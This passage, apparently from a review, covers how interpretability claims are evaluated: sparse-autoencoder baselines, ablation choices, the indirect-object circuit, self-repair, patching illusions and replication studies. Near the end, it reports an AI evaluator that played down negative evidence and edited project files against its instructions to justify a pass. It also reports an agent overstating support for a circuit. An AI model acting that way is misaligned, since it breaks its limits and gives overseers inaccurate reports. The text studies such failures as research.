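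The soft-frozen decoder, which did best on editing, is also less random than it sounds. A direction can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a target at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so reaching 0.6 would mean the direction had learned a lot. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a direction has essentially no chance of starting with a similarity of at least 0.8 to a given feature, but this doesn't rule out partial alignment. Their stricter test is more convincing because it raises the limit to 0.95, which keeps the similarity to a target at right angles below about 0.31, yet the editing score only fell to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64.

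### What a near-tie leaves open

Neither team concludes that trained features are meaningless. Heap and colleagues say autoencoders may well capture more from trained transformers than from random ones. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on autoencoders. Two dictionaries can get the same score and have very different contents, as the entropy results showed. A near-tie removes most of the support the score gave a claim, but doesn't show the claim is false.

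Defenders of autoencoders could also reply that features are meant to work in groups, so testing them singly is the wrong test. Korznikov and colleagues answer that researchers label and steer features one at a time, and that trained autoencoders led by only 3–8% when probes used five features. But five is a small group, and in the table the lead was larger with five features than with one.

Noise also complicates the comparison. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeatedly evaluated one fixed autoencoder on the same Gemma layer and estimated that two single runs of the standard single-feature probing test must differ by 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful. The headline gap of 0.03 is below that. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three seeds, which helps, but a test this noisy is still poor at showing whether two autoencoders differ.

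### Checking the metrics against known answers

Chanin's audit is also a partial defence of probing. It covers SAEBench, the standard set of autoencoder benchmarks, and uses artificial data from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). The data contains 16,384 planted features, many of them arranged in trees where a feature can be active only if its parent is. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on this data and compared each benchmark's ranking of them with how closely their learned directions matched the planted ones.

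Sparse probing ranked the autoencoders fairly well, with rank correlations from 0.48 to 0.87 on tasks involving features the autoencoders had room to learn. This is compatible with the frozen baselines, because rank correlation reflects only order, and a benchmark can rank better autoencoders first even when random ones score just behind them. Probing scores also saturated. Probes using 16 features from nearly any trained autoencoder identified single planted features with over 99% accuracy, although each autoencoder's average similarity to the planted directions was only 0.56 to 0.79.

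Two other benchmarks did much worse. Spurious Correlation Removal tests whether deleting features removes a known bias from a probe. It gave a perfect dictionary, built from the planted features, a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained ones. At some settings, this benchmark and a related one, Targeted Probe Perturbation, gave autoencoders lower scores the longer they trained. Chanin recommends abandoning both.

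Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present their artificial data as a lower bound. The data is constructed as a sum of fixed directions, so an autoencoder that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real language model, but one that succeeds may still fail there. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four architectures on this data, TopK again did best. With 20 active features, its average similarity to the fixed directions was 0.64, compared with 0.31–0.44 for the others.

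Researchers can check features on real data by comparing them with human annotations. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used bird photographs labelled with attributes such as "striped belly", and everyday scenes labelled with the objects in them. For each label, they looked for up to three features that together are active on the images with that label. Their MATCHScore is the average F₁ score over labels, where F₁ = 2PR/(P + R), P is the share of activations that are on images with the label, and R is the share of those images on which the features are active. Large dictionaries match some labels by chance, so the researchers subtracted an untrained autoencoder's score when comparing dictionary sizes.

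Their second metric, TAPAScore, tests whether the matched features respond to a controlled change. An image generator edits one attribute of a bird, such as changing a solid belly to a striped one, and leaves the rest unchanged. The features matched to "striped" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off. The score is the average change in the first group minus the average change in the second, so a perfect score is 1 − (−1) = 2.

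Both metrics clearly separated trained autoencoders from an untrained one and from random activations, and TAPAScore dropped to nearly zero for the latter two. Older metrics mostly did not. One, which measures how similar a feature's most activating images are, barely changed. Another, which measures whether neighbouring images stay neighbours, gave the untrained autoencoder a better score than the trained ones.

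The new metrics can also give conflicting results. On the bird images, larger TopK dictionaries matched the labels better, but their TAPAScores fell sharply, so many of the extra matches were probably only correlations. So far, this evidence covers only image models and labelled concepts. It supports the claim that these autoencoders learned something about birds and objects, but we can learn little from it about features that nobody has labelled.

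Circuit claims can also be tested on networks whose true circuit is known. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a tiny network in which two nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The true circuit contains both nodes. As with the two XOR circuits in one network, A alone, B alone and the pair all get perfect faithfulness scores. Forcing A to 1 while the input is 0 rules out B alone, because the network outputs 1 but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out A alone in the same way. Finding the right interventions in a large model is an open problem.

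Researchers can also train a whole behaviour, a known quirk, into a language model and then check whether interpretability methods reveal it. This test also needs a null baseline. In its autoencoder experiments, *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) gets one by applying the judge that looks for one quirk to models with a different quirk, where any hit is a false positive. Its main finding is that the interpretability of such models depends strongly on how researchers trained them. A method's success on one planted quirk may therefore depend a lot on how the quirk was trained in, and behaviours that arise in ordinary training could be easier or harder to find.

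## Intervention experiments: causal claims and claims of completeness

Because nobody knows a trained language model's true circuit in advance, researchers test a proposed one by changing activations and measuring the effect on the output. A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when researchers remove everything else, or returns when they copy only that component's activation into a run that lacked the behaviour. An intervention is specific if it changes one behaviour without affecting others.

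A component can have one of these properties without the others. In the network with two XOR circuits, each circuit is sufficient and neither is necessary. Token embeddings are necessary for everything a language model does, so ablating them would show nothing specific about refusals or grammar.

### What replaces the missing activation

Later layers take some value from every component as input, so researchers can't delete a component and have to replace its activation instead. Zero is the simplest choice, but it is arbitrary and may be a value the component never takes. Averaging the activation over reference inputs preserves what those inputs have in common and removes what varies between them. Using the activation from a single other input also removes the original information, but it adds information from that other input.

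The choice of what to replace an activation with can decide whether a component counts as part of a circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives an example from a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its algorithm is known exactly. At each position in a string, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are x. One connection carries only the characters' positions to an attention head. Positions are the same in every string, so replacing this activation with one from another string changes nothing, and the connection looks irrelevant. Zeroing it destroys the position information, and the connection looks essential. Both results are correct, but tracking position counts as part of the task only in the second.

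Earlier researchers had used this model to score three automatic methods for finding circuits. The methods ablated components using activations from other inputs, but the researchers compared the results with the zero-ablation circuit, which none of the methods fully recovered. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit that matched the methods' type of ablation, and applied every method to connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

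Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the possible replacement values on one scale. They studied neurons that help language models judge whether a statement is true, using pairs of statements that differ in a single detail. If a neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m, then replacing a with v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a).

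A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two statements, and −1 gives it the value for the opposite answer. If the activation is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, setting it to 3 removes the difference. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −3, which reverses the signal and triples its strength, even if the researcher meant to delete it. Zero would be neutral for a neuron with activations of 4 and −4, because it is halfway between them.

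### The circuit for indirect object identification

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the most studied circuit in a language model. The circuit is in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The model's task is to continue text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object, rather than John, the subject, whose name appears twice.

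A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured the logit difference, here Mary's logit minus John's. Over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the difference averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. But scoring Mary above John is easier than answering correctly. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured 79.7% accuracy on the task.

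Wang and colleagues proposed that the model identifies the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. They assigned these steps to 26 heads.

| Heads | Number | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads | 9 | Detect that a name has occurred before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name |
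| Name movers | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are missing |

They found the heads by working backwards from the output. They replaced only what each head sends directly to the output, using its activation from a sentence with three unrelated names, and checked whether the logit difference fell. This identified the name movers. They then used the same method to find the heads that influence the name movers, and so on. They tested the proposed roles separately. For example, the name movers copied a name in over 95% of trials, compared with under 20% for an average head.

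These experiments left intact the model's MLPs, the layers between the attention layers that process each token separately. Removing any one of the MLPs after the first did little harm, but removing all of them together made the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads therefore can't be the whole mechanism.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. Let M be the full model, C the circuit and K a set of heads. F(C) is the average logit difference when every head outside C takes its average value over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, none repeated. C∖K and M∖K are the circuit and the model with K removed in the same way.

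- Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small.
- Completeness requires |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| to be small for every K within C.
- Minimality requires that, for every head v in C, there is some K for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

The faithfulness gap was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, which is where the circuit's often-quoted score of 87% comes from.

The completeness test is meant to detect redundancy. Suppose a researcher has found only one of the two XOR circuits. Removing it leaves nothing in the proposed explanation, but the full network still works, and the large difference between them shows that the explanation missed something. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried removing random sets and whole classes of heads, and the differences were small. They then built up K step by step to make the difference as large as possible,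 and it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. With those heads removed from both, the circuit no longer behaves like the model. The sets found by this search mixed heads from several classes and mostly had no obvious interpretation.

A simpler but worse version of the circuit, without the backup and negative heads, even scored better on faithfulness, with a gap of only 0.1. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads easily showed that this version was incomplete, but the targeted search found similarly large differences for this version and the full one.

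The minimality criterion is meant to keep irrelevant parts out of a circuit. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler rule, that removing any one component must make the circuit match the model less well. This rule would reject both of two redundant parts, because either can be removed while the other still does the same job. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by removing a chosen set K of other heads, often the rest of the head's class, before testing each head. Removing each of the 26 heads then changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, so all of them contribute, though some contribute very little.

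### One circuit, many scores

Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in different ways. They list six choices that researchers make when ablating, including the replacement value, the token positions, and whether to ablate whole components or single connections. Seven earlier papers had each used a different combination of these choices.

Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections at those positions, which fits the original claim better, the median score was well over 100%. The circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did, so the connections it leaves out must normally weaken that preference. Other changes moved the score too:

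- Replacing activations with ones from single sentences gave lower scores than using averages, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads.
- Ablating at every position in the sentence lowered the scores.
- Averaging over more reference sentences raised them.

A circuit's score also depends on how the results are averaged. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%. Averaging the two sentences' percentages, 75% and 200%, gives about 138%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gave substantially higher scores for their circuit.

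Scores also differed widely between sentences. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably where the model gave the two names nearly equal probabilities. The circuit can therefore do badly on many sentences even when its average score is good.

Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two other circuits. One covers how the model Pythia 2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they replaced all the model's activations with averages, it chose the correct sport about a third of the time, as guessing would. When they used activations from another athlete instead, it was never right, because that athlete always played a different sport. The circuit also scored zero under this second method. This doesn't refute the original researchers, who had only wanted to locate where recall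 happens, but it shows that even a fully ablated model's score depends on the replacement value.

A faithfulness score depends on the ablation method, the prompts and the metric as well as the circuit, so "87% faithful" is hard to interpret without knowing all three. This does not prove the circuits wrong.

### Models that repair themselves

In the intact model, the name movers are the main heads that write the correct name. When Wang and colleagues removed all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. This effect, known as self-repair, makes ablation a poor guide to what a component does in the intact model.

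Wang and colleagues suspected that models learn to compensate for removed components because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, saw the same compensation in models trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it in several models and across ordinary training text, in amounts that varied between attention heads.

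Part of this self-repair comes from the two negative name movers, which lower the score of whichever name the model is about to predict. Ablating the name movers weakens the prediction of the right name, so the negative name movers lower its score by less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in this task to these two heads. Some other heads do little in the intact model and start to help only after the ablation.

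Such dormant backups are hard to find. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement of single components in the intact model. They therefore ablate each head twice, once with the name movers present and once without them, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows when the name movers are missing. A known backup then outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing three other heads with a similar overall effect on the output, instead of the name movers, didn't reveal the backups, so the result depends on which heads are removed and not just on how much their removal affects the output.

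Adding the top-ranked heads to a circuit that lacked its backup heads roughly halved its incompleteness on the paper's measure, from 0.47 to 0.24. The method also beat random additions on eight other models. However, it needs a known set of primary components to start from, so it can extend a circuit but can't show that the result is complete.

Ahmad and colleagues doubt that anything switches on at all. They argue that the compensating components were already working against the main signal, and that their contribution follows a straight line:

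E(λ) = own + γλ,

where λ is the dose applied to the main component, own is what the other component contributes when that signal is absent, and γ is a fixed slope. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −2. The component contributes −1 in the intact model and +1 once the signal is gone. It seems to have changed sides, but its rule is the same. With own at 1 and γ at −1, it would contribute nothing in the intact model and would look like a dormant backup.

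In four language models, 68 of the 81 components the researchers tested had a reliable slope, and lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at doses in between fairly well. For indirect objects, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, all with negative slopes. Standing counterweights are therefore a good explanation for much of self-repair, but they are less convincing as the only explanation. Three heads didn't fit, the line holds only for doses between −1 and 1, and the researchers had selected the 81 components because their weights promote or suppress words for true and false.

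### A patch that works through an unused path

Self-repair can make an important component look unimportant. Patching can also produce the opposite error when researchers replace only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain this with a network of three hidden units:

h = x(1, 0, 1), y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃.

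The output always equals the input. The first unit varies with the input but has an output weight of zero, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Only the third carries the input to the output.

We now patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, from a run with input 3 into a run with input 1. The activations are (3, 0, 3) and (1, 0, 1), and their projections on v are 3/√2 and 1/√2. The difference is √2, so the patch adds √2·v = (1, 1, 0) and changes (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1). The output becomes 0·2 + 2·1 + 1·1 = 3, the same as for input 3, even though v doesn't include the third unit. The difference in projections comes from the disconnected first unit, and the patch changes the output by activating the dormant second unit.

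The researchers then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They trained two directions to switch the model's answer from Mary to John by transferring information about which name came first. One was in an MLP that Wang and colleagues had found unimportant, and the other was in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. In the table, a fall of more than 100% means the model on average came to prefer the wrong name.

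| What the patch replaced | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the name movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

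The residual-stream direction passes both checks. The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and replacing the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the right answer. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the patch created a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. They even found a more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

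Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They ran the first check on (0, 0, 1), the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider correct in the small network. Part of that direction also has no effect on the output. With that part removed, patching along the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), has only 20% of the original effect and gives an output of 1.4 instead of 3. By this standard, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider correct would also be an illusion.

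The example is less conclusive than it seems. Under the same calculation, the supposedly illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, which is more than the correct direction keeps. Rescaling the remaining directions to length one, as an ordinary patch requires, restores the full effect for both. This network's output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer, so the check can't distinguish good directions from bad ones. The check is more informative in GPT-2's MLP, where 768 of the 3,072 dimensions can affect later layers.

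Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments carry more weight. They say that switching 4.2% of answers looks like a failure to find anything, since their own work on another task reached about 85%. They also point out that the logit difference can halve when the probability of the right name drops only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues argue in their original paper that several components often share one signal, and that three with an effect of this size would together switch the answer. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues say that such a direction probably just inserts the other answer and wouldn't work for new facts.

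The two teams mostly agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on names, they switched 70% of answers through the residual stream and 4% through the MLP. The teams disagree about how to describe a direction that works only when somebody intervenes. Wu and colleagues consider it a real fact about the network's causal structure. That is enough for someone who wants to control the model. Makelov and colleagues have the better case for claims about what the model does on ordinary inputs, mainly because of their results with the whole-MLP patch and the random weights. They acknowledge that they can't rule out two real signals in the MLP that cancel out.

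### Finding a fact and editing it

The same distinction helps to explain why causal tracing, a common way to locate a fact in a model, can be a poor guide to where to edit that fact. Causal tracing adds noise to the model's input, restores the original activation in one place at a time, and checks where the right answer returns. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that tracing results did not indicate which MLP layer was best to edit when replacing one fact with another. In one variant of the task, the results did relate to editing success, but the choice of layer predicted it far better.

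Makelov and colleagues explain how an edit to a fact can work through a dormant path in a layer that never stored it. ROME, a well-known editing method, changes an MLP's output weights from W to W + abᵀ, where a and b are vectors. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, this was close to an intervention along a single direction. Without the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention's success score fell below 0.001, on a scale where 1 is complete success. An edit that works this way still succeeds at changing the model, but it isn't evidence about where the model had stored the fact.

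### Steering that works on some inputs

Steering directions are usually averages, which can hide large differences between inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found that a steering vector's effect varied from input to input, and that for some concepts spurious biases accounted for a substantial part of it. The vectors often carried over to new settings, but for several concepts they failed after reasonable changes to the prompt.

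Some of these failures are predictable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) studied steering vectors made by averaging the differences between activations on positive and negative examples. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in a similar direction to their average. If two differences are (1, 1) and (1, −1), for instance, their average is (1, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to it. Steering was also more reliable when the positive and negative activations formed clearly separate groups. Researchers can check both properties before steering.

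Features that look alike may have different effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, describes two features that both activate on the word "green" in similar contexts. When the researchers asked for the colour of grass, inhibiting the first feature changed the answer to red, while inhibiting the second had no effect. But when they asked for the hex code of green, inhibiting the second changed the answer to the code for blue. If they had tested only the grass question, they might have wrongly concluded that the second feature had no causal role.

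The team also asked a language model to predict which of several similar features would change an answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, the model scored 0.457 when given the texts that most activate each feature, and 0.381 when also given the later features that each one connects to. With only ten groups of features, this is weak evidence for the new method. It is still a useful warning about labels, because on this test the model did little better than guessing when it had only the texts that activate each feature.

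### What one intervention study supports

An intervention study can strongly support a causal claim that states its conditions. One such claim about GPT-2 Small is that the 26 heads preserve 87% of the average logit difference on these 15 templates when the other heads are set to their average values over three-name sentences and the MLPs are left intact. Another is that removing the three name movers lowers the difference by 5%. Both claims can be true regardless of how the rest of the mechanism works.

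If ablating a component has no effect, the model may still use that component, because other components may compensate for its loss (self-repair). Changing the answer by patching a direction also isn't enough to show that the model normally uses that direction. To support that claim, researchers should show that the part of the direction that later layers can read differs between ordinary inputs and accounts for most of the patching effect. Replacing the whole component is a useful extra check.

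Calling a circuit "the circuit for X" is a stronger claim than either, because it implies that nothing important is missing and that no other circuit fits equally well. The indirect-object circuit doesn't meet the first condition, since the targeted search found large gaps and the circuit leaves out the MLPs, which the model needs for the task. To defend the stronger claim, researchers would have to define X by its prompts, metric and replacement values, search for backup components after removing the main ones, report results for individual prompts, and compare the circuit with alternative circuits.

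They would also need successful predictions on new inputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding partly as the ability to predict a network's behaviour from knowledge of its mechanisms. Wang and colleagues predicted that if the model discards repeated names, repeating Mary's name should confuse it. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra mention of John left it at 0.4%. This is good evidence that the model relies on detecting repetition. It is much weaker evidence that these particular 26 heads form the circuit, because any other circuit that detects repeated names would make the same mistake.

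## Replications and rival explanations of the same network

The team that makes a claim usually designs and runs the experiments behind it. Other researchers can check the work in three ways, all of which are called replication. They can rerun the original code on the original data, repeat the study with their own code written from the published description, or test the claim on models, prompts or tasks that the first team never used.

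If a paper's code doesn't run, readers can't check the reported number, but the claim may still be true, since a missing file or an updated software library can stop the code from running. If the code runs and gives a different number, the paper contains an error or leaves something out. Getting the same number supports the claim only weakly, because a bug in the code would produce the same wrong number again.

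A failed replication is more serious but harder to interpret. Either team may have made a mistake, or the result may depend on a detail that nobody wrote down. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, the founding statement of a replication group, warns that a replication deserves as much doubt as the original paper. Miller and colleagues, for instance, retested the indirect-object circuit and traced the difference in scores to specific choices about ablation.

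A failed replication on another model limits a claim's scope. If ablating the refusal direction did nothing in a new model, the drop in refusals measured in the original model would still stand, but the general claim that "language models refuse through a single direction" would be false.

Passing all three checks doesn't rule out rival explanations. Two teams published rival explanations of a network small enough to test on every possible input.

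### One small network, two accounts

There are 120 ways to reorder five objects, and doing one reordering and then another always gives one of the same 120. These reorderings, with the rule for combining them, form the group S₅. The network receives two reorderings, x and y, and must name the combined one, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. It looks up one list of numbers for x and another for y, adds the two lists, sets negative sums to zero (ReLU) and computes a score for each of the 120 answers. In training, it first memorises its examples and only much later starts to answer new pairs correctly.

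Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. A representation, in the mathematical sense, assigns a matrix ρ(x) to each reordering x so that ρ(x)ρ(y) is the matrix for the combined reordering. The proposed algorithm looks up the two matrices, multiplies them and scores each candidate answer z by

tr(ρ(x)ρ(y)ρ(z⁻¹)),

where z⁻¹ undoes z and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Rotations show why this works. A turn of 90° followed by one of 30° makes 120°. Undoing the candidate 120° leaves no rotation, and the trace of that 2×2 matrix is 2. Undoing the candidate 60° leaves a turn of 60°, with a trace of 2cos 60° = 1. The right answer gets the highest score.

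Stander, Yu and colleagues studied the same task with the same architecture in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). They concluded that the network checks whether a reordering belongs to sets such as "all reorderings that move the object in place 1 to place 5". These sets are cosets, which are copies of a smaller group shifted by one fixed reordering.

One of their example neurons helps detect whether two reorderings, applied in turn, move the object in place 1 to place 5. It assigns the first reordering 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 if that object goes to place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, respectively. It assigns the second reordering −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 if the object that ends up in place 5 comes from place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The two numbers add up to zero only if they refer to the same place, which means that the object makes the full move. ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, so the network needs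 a second neuron with the signs reversed to detect them. Neurons for all 25 pairs of places together determine the answer.

### The evidence each side relied on

Chughtai and colleagues compared the network's scores with those of their algorithm. Two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores: a single number that records whether a reordering is even or odd, and a 4×4 matrix. They also recovered the product matrices from the neurons almost exactly. Finally, they removed the part of the neurons' activity that matched the 4×4 product. This ablation raised the loss, a measure of error, from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. Removing parts that the algorithm treats as noise did not raise the loss.

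Most of this evidence fits the coset explanation equally well. For the 4×4 representation, the trace equals the number of objects that the candidate and the right answer put in the same place, minus one. A network that counts shared cosets of the kind above computes the same number without multiplying matrices. Stander and colleagues prove a more general link between shared cosets and traces. They also report that they could not find the stored matrices or the multiplication step, except in the trivial even-or-odd case.

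Stander and colleagues based their own confidence on interventions in 128 trained networks. Accuracy fell to 0% when they reversed the sign of one input's contribution, which stops the numbers from cancelling, but stayed at 100% when they reversed both, which preserves the cancellation. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which lets a neuron detect negative sums as well, lowered the loss. They considered this last result strange under the matrix account but natural under their own.

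### A third account, and its limits

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how ReLU could multiply matrices. The coset account requires certain sums to cancel, but many sets of values meet that requirement, and some of them would make a network that performs badly. (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues are a different team from the one that answered Makelov and colleagues.)

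The new account starts with five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, one point for each object. Reordering the objects swaps the points around. The network's score for a candidate z is roughly a sum over all 25 ordered pairs of points b and b′:

score(z) = −Σ [b · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′] × ReLU[v · (b − b′)],

where v is a fixed vector. When z is the right answer, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ moves nothing, so ρ leaves every point where it is. A point paired with itself then contributes zero because b − b′ is zero. Two different points of length one have a dot product of −1/4, the lowest possible value for any pair, and the minus sign in front turns it into a positive contribution. A wrong candidate moves some b′ onto a different point b. Their dot product becomes 1, and the pair can lower the score. No wrong candidate can therefore beat the right one.

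The numbers that a neuron assigns to one input fit this pattern if and only if they have both properties that the earlier teams had found. The account also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size, which was a puzzle in the first study. The common one needs 25 neurons and the rare one at least 100.

Wu and colleagues tested each explanation by turning it into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. If the explanation captures what the network does, the program can take shortcuts and still prove a high accuracy. They trained 100 networks on S₅. The program based on cosets guaranteed 0% for all of them, and they could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix explanation either. The program based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 networks and took about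 a third of the time needed to check every input.

A failed guarantee doesn't refute an explanation, because the program may have made overly cautious assumptions. The intervention results are more damaging. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset explanation cannot hold, and got results in the same direction. The experiments that had convinced Stander and colleagues would therefore have favoured the coset explanation even where it was false.

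Lan and colleagues use this dispute to argue for auditing interpretability research, and say the first two papers can't be compared because their methods were inconsistent. But those two teams used the same task and architecture. They lacked a test that only one of their accounts would pass. The claims about individual neurons held up in all 100 networks, but both claims to have explained the whole algorithm were too strong. Wu and colleagues say they understand only about half of their networks. Researchers who study language models have far more neurons to explain and cannot check every input, so they have less reason to trust a first complete explanation.

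### Thirty studies and an automated evaluator

The three teams at least had working code. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 interpretability projects to see how often the code, results and conclusions were consistent. An AI agent had produced 20 of them: ten attempts to replicate known findings, such as the indirect-object circuit, and ten investigations of open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other ten were code repositories from human research.

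The researchers built an evaluator, MechEvalAgent, on the coding agent Claude Code. It reads the plan, code and report, runs the code, and tries the finding on a new model or example. A fresh session attempts the replication without access to the report. The evaluator answers a list of yes-or-no questions and goes through each project three times, and a failure in any run counts as a failure.

| Measure | Failure rate |
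|---|---|
| Projects with at least one reproducibility failure | over 90% |
| Projects with at least one failure of coherence between plan, results and conclusions | 80% |
| Checks on running the code, on average | 60% |
| Consistency checks, on average | 27.3% |
| Consistency: no error bars or significance tests | 80% |
| Consistency: choices or conclusions not justified | 23.3% |
| Consistency: code did not follow the plan | 23.3% |

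These figures sound worse than they are. Missing error bars account for more than half of the consistency failures, and the averages imply that only about one project in thirty drew conclusions that contradicted its recorded results. The checks on running the code also cover redundant code, and the evaluator and human experts agreed on redundancy only 30–40% of the time. The three-run rule also adds false alarms. If the evaluator wrongly failed a sound item 10% of the time, three independent runs would produce at least one false failure 27% of the time. On average, human repositories passed 78.9% of the checks, and the two groups of agent projects passed about 75%.

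Some of the failures were real problems. In one project, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had tested only the first 20 examples. The correlation on the full dataset was 0.72. A human-written repository lacked the code for two experiments described in the paper.

Three of the researchers served as the human experts, one for each project, and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of those and 51 others. Agreement with the experts was above 80% but fell to about 45% when the evaluator couldn't see or run the code. This is good evidence that running code finds problems that reading a report misses. It doesn't give a replication rate for published interpretability research, because two thirds of the projects were written by an agent for the study and many failures concern documentation.

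### Scoring automated researchers by replication

Evaluators can test an AI system that does interpretability research by comparing its replication with the published answer, but the system may have read that answer in training. In the indirect-object project, the agent wrote that its results strongly supported the expected circuit, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent was repeating a memorised conclusion. Hiding the report from the replicating agent doesn't remove the original paper from its training data.

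The published answer may also be incomplete. In early 2023, an evaluator that used the matrix account as its answer key would have marked a system wrong for discovering cosets. Scoring the system on its own tests, such as how well its circuit predicts new results, would reduce this problem.

Automated evaluators can be too lenient as well. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes played down negative evidence or edited a project's files to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade edits. Stricter prompts nearly stopped this, and the researchers also restricted the agent's access to files. The checklist is crude, since its yes-or-no answers count a small numerical difference and a missing experiment as equal failures. Taking the majority of the three runs raised agreement with the experts to 89.4%, but it can't correct a mistake that the evaluator makes every time.

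### From one model to others

To test whether a mechanism exists in another model, researchers first have to say what would count as the same mechanism. Attention head 3 in layer 5 has no special connection with head 3 in layer 5 of another model, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which mechanisms might correspond:

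- **Function.** Some component in each model does the same job.
- **Position.** The components sit at a similar depth.
- **Development.** They appear at a similar point in training.
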